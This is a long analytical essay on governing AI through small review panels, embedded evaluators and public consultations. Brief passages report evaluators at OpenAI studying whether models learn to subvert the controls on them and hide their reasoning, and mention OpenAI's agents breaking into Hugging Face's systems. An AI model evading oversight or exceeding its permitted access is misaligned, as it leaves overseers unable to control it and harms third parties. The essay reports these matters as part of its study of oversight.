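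Suzanne Nossel, another Board member, draws on her experience there in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. Her title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A company that controls the norm binding it can loosen that norm, as Meta did in January 2025 with its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later, the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its regular procedure.

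However, governments drafted the covenant in the 1960s as rules for governments. The covenant protects freedom of expression, but nobody can derive from it how many successful attacks on a safeguard are too many. Reviewers who apply it to a new AI model have to fill in most of the detail, so they partly make the norm they claim to apply. A company's technical standard can be very precise, but it has no public authority. The first two premises are therefore hard to satisfy together.

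Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models may have both weaknesses. The document, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave. Its main author was Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, and a handful of colleagues contributed. Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, describes an 80-page text full of aspirations, such as being caring and wise. Yoshino and Lemos endorse her complaint that it has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise any rights for Claude's users. A review panel could hardly use it as it stands, since two reviewers might easily disagree about whether an answer was wise. But it was written for training a model, where judgement may be more useful than rules a panel could enforce.

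A few people can draft a norm for everyone if a body with public authority then adopts it. The American rules on medical and behavioural research go back to the Belmont Report of 1979, which a commission of 11 people wrote. Congress had ordered that the commission be set up, and federal agencies later invited public comment and turned the report's principles into binding regulations. A company can also invite the public to help write its constitution, but that alone would not give the document the force of law.

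### Should experts or the public choose the norm?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether experts in ethics or the people affected should decide what constrains an AI system. They start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter, how much weight each deserves, whether such questions have a single right answer, and how anyone could find it. Nobody can therefore justify a norm by showing that it is correct, a problem they call the justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic methods want to fill this gap with a political justification, namely that everyone who has to live under the norm had a say in it.

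This objection to leaving norms to experts is serious but not decisive. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising democratic argument is that experts who impose norms through an AI system would be coercing its users. That argument works only if a system's norms can coerce people, the coercion is illegitimate, and a democratic process could make it legitimate but an expert process could not. None of these conditions is obviously met. For example, somebody who dislikes one chatbot's values can switch to another, at least while there are several to choose from.

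Some advocates of the democratic approach argue instead that a large public is more likely to find the right norm, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. Steingrüber and Baum reply that a large group of experts could claim the same advantage. The theorem also presupposes that there is a right answer, which fits badly with the uncertainty that motivated the democratic approach. Steingrüber and Baum lean towards a mixture in which, for example, the public could say which considerations matter, and experts could add any that were overlooked or veto particular ones.

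The philosopher John Rawls gave an early account of how a few people's judgments might support a norm for everybody. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he described "competent judges", who need only normal intelligence but must know the relevant facts, be willing to reconsider their opinions, and be able to imagine other people's interests sympathetically. They judge real conflicts in which they have nothing to gain or lose. Philosophers then look for principles that explain the judgments these people agree on, and use those principles to resolve harder cases.

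Unlike norm-committed reviewers, Rawls's judges must not reach their judgments by consciously applying a principle, because the judgments could not then serve as evidence for that principle. But Rawls also wanted the judgments to be stable, meaning that other competent judges would make the same ones at other times and places. This is close to the replacement test. The test is much harder to pass when the judges come from different cultures than when they all attended the same few universities, and 11 like-minded people could easily mistake their own agreement for everyone's.

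### How often competent reviewers disagree

Research ethics committees have used small panels to apply published norms for decades. In the United States, where they are called institutional review boards, federal rules require at least five members, including at least one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. The same person can fill the last two places. To approve a study, more than half of the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and more than half of those present must vote in favour. A committee of five can therefore meet with three members and approve a study with two votes.

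The lay member and the outside member are there to notice what a group of colleagues may miss, such as a consent form that no patient would understand. They cannot statistically represent the public. The committee's authority comes from the regulations, which require it to check, among other things, that the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits.

Reviewers can interpret "reasonable" very differently. In *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Goldman and Katz sent the same three deliberately flawed studies to committees at major American universities and found that the committees applied ethical and scientific standards very differently. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Green and colleagues describe seeking the approval they needed from 43 sites of the American health service for veterans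 for one low-risk study of medical care. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky.

If we pick two of those 43 sites at random, there is a 56 per cent chance that they treated the study in the same way, but a 95 per cent chance that they agreed on whether it could go ahead. Whether the committees pass the replacement test therefore depends on what counts as the decision. The final answer may matter most to the patients, but the difference between a quick review and a full one also mattered to the researchers, who spent 19 months getting the approvals.

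Even 95 per cent agreement can be mostly due to chance. Two committees that each approved 95 per cent of studies at random would agree 90.5 per cent of the time. A fair test has to compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, and it should include plenty of difficult cases.

In 2014, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26 per cent. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so they would have disagreed on about 35 per cent if they had decided at random. Each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. This was a hard test, because places were limited and many papers were about equally good. But the reviewers were experts with shared instructions, much like the people who would sit on a technical AI panel.

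Verdicts may differ because different people interpret a norm differently, or because the same people decide differently on another day. Hu and colleagues studied this problem with repeated juries on online moderation in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (2021). Repeating a jury with the same members helps to separate the two causes. If the same group changes its verdict, choosing the members more carefully will not help much, and the organiser should work on the norm or the procedure instead.

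An organiser can usually get more agreement by writing a more precise norm. With the limit of 10 successful attacks in 1,000, reviewers have almost nothing to disagree about. But a company could train its model to resist exactly those 1,000 attacks, and the reviewers would have to approve it even if they could all see that it was unsafe. Letting them refuse in such cases solves this problem but brings back some of the disagreement.

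Precedents also narrow disagreement over time, as reviewers learn what "proportionate" has meant in similar cases. But the people who decide the first cases then have far more influence than those who come later, so a new AI panel's membership matters most in the years before it has precedents.

The US Supreme Court has more than two centuries of precedent, and its nine justices are unanimous in a large share of cases. Presidents and senators still fight over appointments because they expect a different justice to decide some of the most important cases differently. This suggests that the argument for small panels has exceptions.

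The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast offer a partial reply in *What Is Law?* (2012). They ask how a society can maintain norms when most enforcement comes from ordinary people, who criticise or refuse to deal with those who break the rules. People will only make this effort if they expect others to punish the same behaviour, so they need an institution that classifies behaviour as acceptable or not in a stable, clear, neutral and impersonal way. On this view, it may not matter much that another panel would have drawn the line elsewhere, as long as there is a single line that everyone knows.

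This works well for conventions, such as which form of safety report companies must publish. It is much less convincing when where the panel draws the line determines who bears a serious risk. For example, people who live near a power grid that a released model could help attack need the panel to be more than predictable.

### Commitment and independence

The third premise concerns the reviewers' motives. Many proposals for AI start from the fact that a company can pressure people it pays, appoints or can dismiss. Yoshino and Lemos want irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, and removal only for cause. Meta finances the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, but it also created the Board and limited what it may review. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* calls for an independent layer of accountability between corporate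 self-regulation and the state, which a body founded by one company only partly provides.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over its company than the Oversight Board has over Meta, because directors appointed by the Trust hold a majority on Anthropic's board. Yoshino and Lemos call the Trust innovative but object to its secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, trustees serve terms of only one year, and shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override the Trust. Trustees who face reappointment every year may hesitate to upset people, though under Anthropic's original plan they choose their own successors, which would reduce the company's leverage.

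The trustees are not fully norm-committed reviewers. They choose directors and do not publish reasoned decisions on particular models. Their purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, and two equally sincere people could disagree about whether releasing a model serves it. The Trust would probably fail the replacement test even if its trustees were perfectly independent, so it matters a great deal who they are.

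The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 come closer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun work inside the company. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, hold no equity in Anthropic, and not depend on it financially or operationally. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

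The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings. They should also be protected against retaliatory lawsuits and be confident that their funding will continue after an unflattering report.

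These conditions deal with the company's influence but not with what evaluators have in common. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the Forum's 12 member organisations share people, and that many grew with money from the effective altruism movement, much of it meant for work on existential risk. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce, and both groups are now assessing OpenAI. Such ties do not show that anybody's findings are wrong, but they would make agreement between METR and Transluce weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with different funders and different worries.

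Who picks the reviewers also matters. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private regulators, and developers must pay one of them for oversight. The article objects that letting a developer choose its auditor creates a conflict of interest. It proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that an insurer who misjudged a risk would lose its own money. The insurer would then have good reason to accurately assess the harms it would have to pay for, but little reason to consider others.

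Research ethics committees, too, are only partly independent of the people they review. A university usually appoints the committee that reviews its own staff, and the rules guarantee only one outsider, even though governments have regulated these committees for half a century.

### What the evaluators at OpenAI can decide

The four organisations that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens during OpenAI's internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These are definite claims that another competent team could check.

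Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

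OpenAI says it wants assessors with diverse expertise and approaches. But because the four assessors have largely different questions, the public will seldom learn whether one would have contradicted another. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's employees. That would be a continuous replacement test, but only if at least two evaluators examine the same thing.

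In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi points out the more basic problem that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will learn useful facts about models, but nobody has asked them to judge the company against a norm.

### Seeing and correcting mistakes

Courts can rely on small panels partly because the losing side can appeal to a higher court and anyone can read the judgment. The fourth premise requires similar checks for AI. The Oversight Board publishes its reasons, so critics can compare a new decision with earlier ones. Ethics committees in the United States generally do not publish theirs, and the federal rules give a researcher no outside body to appeal to.

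The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under different publication rules. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may remove only certain material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. thezvi reports that OpenAI cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

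Information from conversations is harder to publish. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee contacts the team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This might well deter an employee who knows of a serious problem from contacting the team. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also gets to approve the members of some teams.

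Apollo's right to describe its restrictions is valuable because readers will know where evidence is missing, though they still cannot tell whether it would have changed their minds. Since publishing everything would be dangerous, a second group of reviewers with the same access could check the first group's work in private and publish only whether it agreed. Outsiders would then have to trust two groups, but a mistake by one of them would be more likely to be noticed.

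A small team can also miss things because there is too much to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated, with a total of six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compared them with the larger teams of examiners who work inside big banks.

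His objection is about finding facts, which is a different job from deciding what a norm requires. Five people can decide whether 40 successful attacks are too many, but they may need 50 others to organise the attacks and check the results. The Oversight Board has policy staff who help its members with research. Employing more staff is easier than enlarging the panel, but the staff then choose much of what the members see. Two panels that rely on the same staff report can both miss what it leaves out, so in a replacement test the second panel sometimes needs its own investigators.

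### Running the replacement test

An oversight body could test itself by giving some of its cases to two panels, as the organisers of the Coventry and Manchester juries did with their question. Each panel should write its reasons before seeing the other's. The reasons matter because two panels may agree on one case for reasons that would make them disagree on the next. If one panel blocks a model because the tests were poor and the other because the safeguards failed, they will disagree once the company improves its tests.

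The test takes many cases. If panels disagree about 10 per cent of the time, an organiser needs about 138 double reviews to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. That is more than half the decisions the Oversight Board has issued since it began work in 2020. Even after twenty double reviews without a disagreement, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent. An AI company may make only a few major releases a year, so its panel would have to practise on past or invented cases. These are less realistic, but organisers can make them as difficult as they like.

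Somebody also has to decide who counts as a qualified reviewer. If a company keeps the list and includes only people who share its outlook, every panel drawn from it may agree, but their agreement will not be evidence about the norm. A more demanding test would have a regulator, a consumer group and a scientific academy each nominate reviewers, then compare panels drawn from the different lists. If those panels still agree, it is reasonable to let five people decide. If they keep disagreeing according to who nominated them, the norm has left a value judgment open, and adding more reviewers of the same kind will not give anyone the authority to make it.

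## Broad consultation on AI in practice: numbers, methods and effects

When a norm leaves a value judgment open, a company can ask the public instead of its reviewers. Since 2022, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have done this in consultations of between 257 and nearly 81,000 people. A small panel would replace consultations like these, so it matters who took part, how the organisers combined the answers and whether the company then acted differently.

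### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how this worked:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. It could not match them on race.
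2. On Polis, the platform where people vote on each other's statements, participants marked each statement "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Moderators removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organisers kept the statements that both groups liked.
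5. The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training a model.

The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 86 per cent of both groups agree, the score is 0.74. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree, support in the whole sample is still about 86 per cent, but the score is only 0.67. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would have passed. This protects the smaller group, but the degree of protection depends on the number of groups. With three groups, 86 per cent agreement in each would have scored 0.64 and failed.

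The organisers, rather than the public, chose the cut-off. They kept the participants' 95 highest-scoring ideas to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, mainly because they knew that their training method worked with a document of that length.

The thousand participants cast an average of 34 votes each. Even if every vote had gone to one of the 275 surviving statements, each statement would have received about 139 votes on average, far fewer than the number of participants.

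Participants agreed on most statements, but the scoring rule discarded many of those they disagreed on. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists two statements that failed for lack of consensus. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual rights, and the other individual liberty above collective welfare. A company most needs the public's answer on this kind of question. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between the adopted principles.

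Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by the company. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. In a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, although Anthropic calls the difference "clear but small". The models scored within half a percentage point of each other in language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report a barely statistically significant gap in harmlessness, equivalent to raters preferring one model about 53 per cent of the time, while Anthropic reports no significant difference in its post.

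The public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum than the other model's answers were. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, which fits the participants' wish for impartiality. A model can therefore follow the public's rules and still give answers that differ from the public's. Nobody directly tested whether either model followed its constitution.

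The effect on Anthropic's products was small. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released.

### Meta's forums

Participants in Meta's Community Forums spend more time on a question than Polis voters do. As Meta describes the method, polling firms and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab recruit a sample in each country. Participants read briefing materials, talk by video in groups of eight to ten with an automated moderator, and put questions to experts. They fill in a survey before and after the forum but do not vote on a final text, so Meta receives survey results and a summary of the discussions rather than a decision.

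| Forum | Countries | Participants | Average per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | 5 | 257 | 51 |
| Bullying and harassment in the metaverse, 2022 | 32 | 6,488 | 203 |
| Generative AI, 2023 | 4 | 1,545 | 386 |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 5 | 887 | 177 |
| AI agents, 2025 | 2 | 503 | 252 |

The largest forum had only about half as many people per country as the 2023 forum that followed it, so its results are less informative about any one country, though more informative about the world as a whole.

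Dividing participants into small groups provides more statistical information than putting them all in one room. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that the 1,545 people in the 2023 forum met in 166 groups. If the correlation is 0.05 between members of the same group and zero between groups, they provide as much information as about 1,090 independent people. In a single room, with the same correlation between everyone, they would be equivalent to fewer than 20. Shared briefing materials could still bias every group, as shared witnesses could in Coventry and Manchester.

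Meta says the metaverse forum played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the 2023 forum helped a team decide that AI agents should start with a more neutral style by default. Participants also agreed overwhelmingly that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve their experience, as long as users know about it, and this informed the company's approach to chatbot memory. These are Meta's own accounts, and it is hard to know what the company would have done without the forums. A company selling personalised chatbots may have wanted them to remember users' conversations anyway.

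Meta later promised to be more open about how it uses the results, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, lists what participants said and does not name any product that changed as a result.

The 2025 forum included five more companies: Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Sharing a forum makes it harder for any one company to choose only questions that suit it, though all the companies may want to avoid the same ones.

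### OpenAI's surveys and Anthropic's interviews

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded 10 outside teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of asking the public about AI. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, complains in Noema that OpenAI never followed it up on a scale that matched the company's reach. In a separate pilot with OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans which risks of language models worried them most and produced a ranked list. Its *Alignment Assemblies* says the list would inform model tests and release criteria, but does not name a release that the list affected.

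In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the participants largely agreed with the document and that the company adopted changes where they did not. This is better evidence of influence than a statement that a forum "informed" a strategy, because outsiders can compare the old and new versions of the document, although OpenAI still decided which changes to make.

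The largest consultation was Anthropic's. In one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. Landemore contrasts this with the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which a small team wrote without the users' participation. The interviews show that a company can ask tens of thousands of people open-ended questions within days, but they are much weaker evidence that it will act on the answers.

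### Large is not the same as representative

All of the nearly 81,000 people interviewed were Claude users. This excluded people who avoid AI, including those who lost work to it. Users who agree to talk to an AI interviewer may also differ from those who decline.

The Americans who wrote the constitution were a much better sample, but the organisers had filtered them too. To take part, people had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Without this filter, Anthropic's pilot studies had produced confused, off-topic statements. But in March 2023 only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, according to the figure Huang and colleagues cite. The participants could match the census on age and income and still be far more interested in AI than the general public.

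Meta's 2023 forum suggests that whether participants have used a chatbot affects their views. About 60 per cent of its participants had used ChatGPT, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024). Where users and non-users differed, non-users were generally more cautious. For example, they were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive.

Suppose that 60 per cent of a population use chatbots, and that 60 per cent of users but only 30 per cent of everyone else support a proposal. Overall support is then 48 per cent, so the proposal should fail. A survey of users alone would show about 60 per cent support, 12 points too high, whether it reached 1,000 users or 81,000. A random panel of 17 people from the whole population would typically be off by the same amount. A random panel of 150 would typically be off by about 4 points, so in this example it would usually measure public support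 more accurately than a survey of every user.

The comparison is a little unfair to surveys, since organisers can give more weight to groups that are underrepresented in a sample. But they cannot do this for a group with no members in the sample, and a random panel also has gaps if most people decline the invitation.

### Training a model on a panel drawn by lot

AI companies already learn from large groups of raters who compare models' answers during training, but nobody chose these raters to represent the public. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether drawing a panel from the raters would produce a model closer to the public's values.

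Sana and colleagues took 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public data set in which people from several countries scored models' answers and gave details about themselves. They then used LEXIMIN, an algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 who matched American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. This was the largest panel that could meet all the quotas. Only 56 of its members were based in the United States.

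They then trained several versions of Llama, Meta's freely available model family. A "hard panel" version was trained only on data from the 145. A "soft panel" version was trained on data from everybody, with each rater weighted by their chance of selection in the lottery. A third version used a subset of PRISM that its creators had marked as representative of the United States, and a fourth used all raters without these weights. A fifth had no such training.

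GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions about the 75 principles in the 2023 public constitution, then ranked the five versions' answers by how well they followed the principles. It ranked the answers to each question five times, in random order. The table lists the four trained versions from best to worst. The untrained version came last.

| Version | Raters | Comparisons between answers | Approximate passes through the data |
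|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| All raters | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |

For the largest model, the hard panel's answers beat the all-rater version's 61.8 per cent of the time and the US subset's 57.6 per cent of the time. The soft panel's answers beat the all-rater version's only 52.0 per cent of the time. The order was the same for two smaller models, and the soft panel's advantage grew with model size.

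The experiment does not quite show that 145 representative people are better than 1,394 unrepresentative ones. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training objective is the average of the objectives of all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If representativeness were the whole explanation, the soft panel should have done about as well as a typical hard panel. The one hard panel they drew may have been lucky, and their confidence intervals do not account for this possibility.

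Repetition is another possible explanation. All versions trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data went through it more often (last column). Sana and colleagues checked this by training the hard panel and US subset versions for fewer steps, so that they changed about as much as the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank modestly. But none of the five versions was trained on 145 randomly chosen raters, and that comparison would be the simplest way to separate the effect of a representative panel from that of a small one.

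The comparison between the soft panel and all-rater versions is the cleanest of the three because both used the same data. It suggests that weighting raters to resemble the public helps slightly. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of models and relied on an automated judge, and that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values. The benchmark was also easy in one respect, because the public constitution contained only principles its participants had largely agreed on.

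### What numbers buy and what discussion buys

Large numbers of participants are most useful for finding rare objections. If one person in 1,000 would spot a particular problem with a proposed rule, a random panel of 100 has a 10 per cent chance of including such a person. A consultation of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and one of 6,488 has a chance of more than 99 per cent.

Larger samples also make it possible to estimate the views of small groups. A minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have about 65 members in a random sample the size of the metaverse forum, enough for a rough estimate of what they think, but only about one on a panel of 100. The European Citizens' Panel that discussed AI among other topics in 2026 had about 150 members, an average of fewer than six for each of the EU's 27 countries, which is too few to estimate public opinion in a country such as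 Portugal.

But organisers can still lose a rare objection when they combine the answers. On Polis, an objection that only one participant understands will get few votes in favour and fall below the cut-off, even if it is correct. In a jury room, that participant can explain it to everyone else. Organisers of a broad consultation could get some of the same benefit by having someone read the unpopular statements too.

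Discussion also produces conditional answers. In the 2025 forum, participants accepted AI agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they became open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. A survey can offer such a condition, but only if its designers think of it beforehand.

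In the release example, a survey would show that a fifth of the population ranks release to vetted users last. It might take a conversation to learn that these people object to privileged access, and that some would accept vetted release if the company set a date for opening the model to everyone.

Discussion can change opinions as well as explain them. In 2023 the views of users and non-users generally moved closer together, and participants became more positive about AI, especially those who had known little about it. The organisers surveyed a control group in each country, which strengthens the evidence that the forum caused these changes. The control groups cannot show whether other participants, the experts or the briefing materials persuaded people, which matters when the event's sponsor sells chatbots. For the 2025 forum, outside academics and civil society groups checked the materials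 for balance and accuracy.

### How much power a consultation has

A consultation's size does not show how much power it has. Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels, a scale for how far an organisation has handed a type of decision over to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
| L1 | Gives advice when the organisation asks for it |
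| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition is met |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

They place Anthropic's constitution exercise and Meta's forums on AI at L1. OpenAI's 2025 survey seems to belong there too, because the company kept control of the document. The decisions of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts are at L4, although Meta did not design the Board to be democratically representative. So at Meta, about 20 people have binding power over posts, while the thousands who took part in forums could only advise.

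Anthropic could have reached L2 without recruiting anyone else. It would have needed to set rules in advance for merging, rewording and rejecting the statements. If it had made a binding commitment to adopt the result, the same exercise would have reached L3.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation may bind itself to a poor decision if the participants are unrepresentative or badly informed, or if the process is easy to manipulate. They therefore assess a process's quality separately from its power. They also ask whether the organisation can carry out the decision and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. By these standards, it was probably wise not to make the 2023 constitution binding, because each statement received few votes and the participants had learned little before voting.

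Ovadya and colleagues argue that the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot easily opt out and is important enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is choosing the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

### Combining the two

Broad consultation and discussion can each do part of the work, as in Camden, where 41 residents took up the answers of more than 1,200. Landemore proposes something similar for the whole world, in three tiers:

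1. AI models put questions to as many people as possible and turn the answers into an interim draft of a global constitution for AI within months. The results would show where regions disagree instead of averaging them.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

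Each tier is slower than the last but gives people more opportunity to argue. If time runs out, there will at least be a draft. Landemore expects the final text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

The first tier depends heavily on the models that summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 advanced models with surveys from 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent and tended to reduce the world's moral diversity. She proposes having several models debate the draft to record their disagreements, but concedes that a few companies would still control the models.

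She also admits that a first draft from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She answers that many early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. This is a good reason to make the draft easy to change, but a less convincing reason to follow it in the meantime. People who join at the third tier may also find that the first tier has already decided which questions are open.

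A council of 100 people drawn by lot would be a much cheaper mixed design for a single company's constitution. It could start where the 2023 exercise stopped. The company would adopt the statements that participants in a broad consultation agreed on, and give the council those that divided them, such as the two on liberty and the common good, along with any rare objections that the voting had obscured. The members could work in ten groups of ten, as in Meta's forums, and write rules for what the model should do when principles conflict. The council would remain at L1 if it only made recommendations, but would be at L2 if its text took effect unless the company vetoed it on grounds published beforehand.

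## Why outsiders accept or reject a panel's decision

A council of 100 people chosen by lottery might write rules for a model that hundreds of millions of people use. People without a seat could object that the council has no right to decide for them, which is a problem of authority, or they could reject its rules, which is a problem of acceptance.

### The objection from blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has made the best-known case against giving mini-publics binding powers. Lafont (2017) acknowledges the attraction, which is that members turn uninformed opinion into considered opinion and should therefore make better decisions. But in her book *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that this would be undemocratic however good the decisions were. Her argument has four steps:

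1. In a democracy, citizens should be able to see the laws they obey as their own, so they need some way to shape those laws or contest them.
2. A mini-public may resemble the public when it first meets. But its members change their minds as they learn, while everyone else carries on as before. By the time the members vote, their views no longer mirror the public's.
3. Outsiders did not choose the members and cannot remove them. They also have no way of knowing whether most members share their interests and values.
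4. If the decision is binding, outsiders have to follow it anyway. Lafont calls this blind deference.

Voters often defer to others, for example when they leave tax policy to a party. But they know roughly what the party stands for, and they can vote for a different one next time. Lafont thinks people can reasonably trust decision-makers only if they broadly share the decision-makers' political views or have some other reason to trust their judgement.

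In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of "blind". A good report could provide the information outsiders lack, but the political sense is the most troublesome for a panel with binding powers, because people can read all of its reasoning and still have no means of changing the result.

Lafont would keep mini-publics. In passages from *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), she suggests that minorities could use them to challenge an entrenched majority, by pointing out that a group of ordinary citizens reached a different view after studying the question. The mini-public would then start a public debate rather than settle one.

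### Two kinds of reply

Hélène Landemore, who also proposed the three-tier global constitution, defends a much stronger role for lotteries. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that elections are just one democratic way to choose representatives, and that they favour people who are rich, eloquent or well connected, a flaw that lotteries avoid by giving everyone the same chance. She proposes an assembly of 150 to 1,000 people that outsiders can follow and send proposals to. A majority of voters could authorise the institution as a whole, though not each member.

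This answers part of Lafont's objection, since people who voted to set up a lottery have some reason to accept its results. The equal chance of a seat is a weaker answer, because that chance may be tiny. In a country of 40 million adults, ten panels of 100 a year would provide 60,000 seats over 60 years, giving each person about a 0.15 per cent chance of ever serving, so taking turns at governing would be mostly symbolic. It would be realistic in a town of 10,000, where two panels of 40 a year would provide 4,800 seats in the same period, or nearly one for every two residents.

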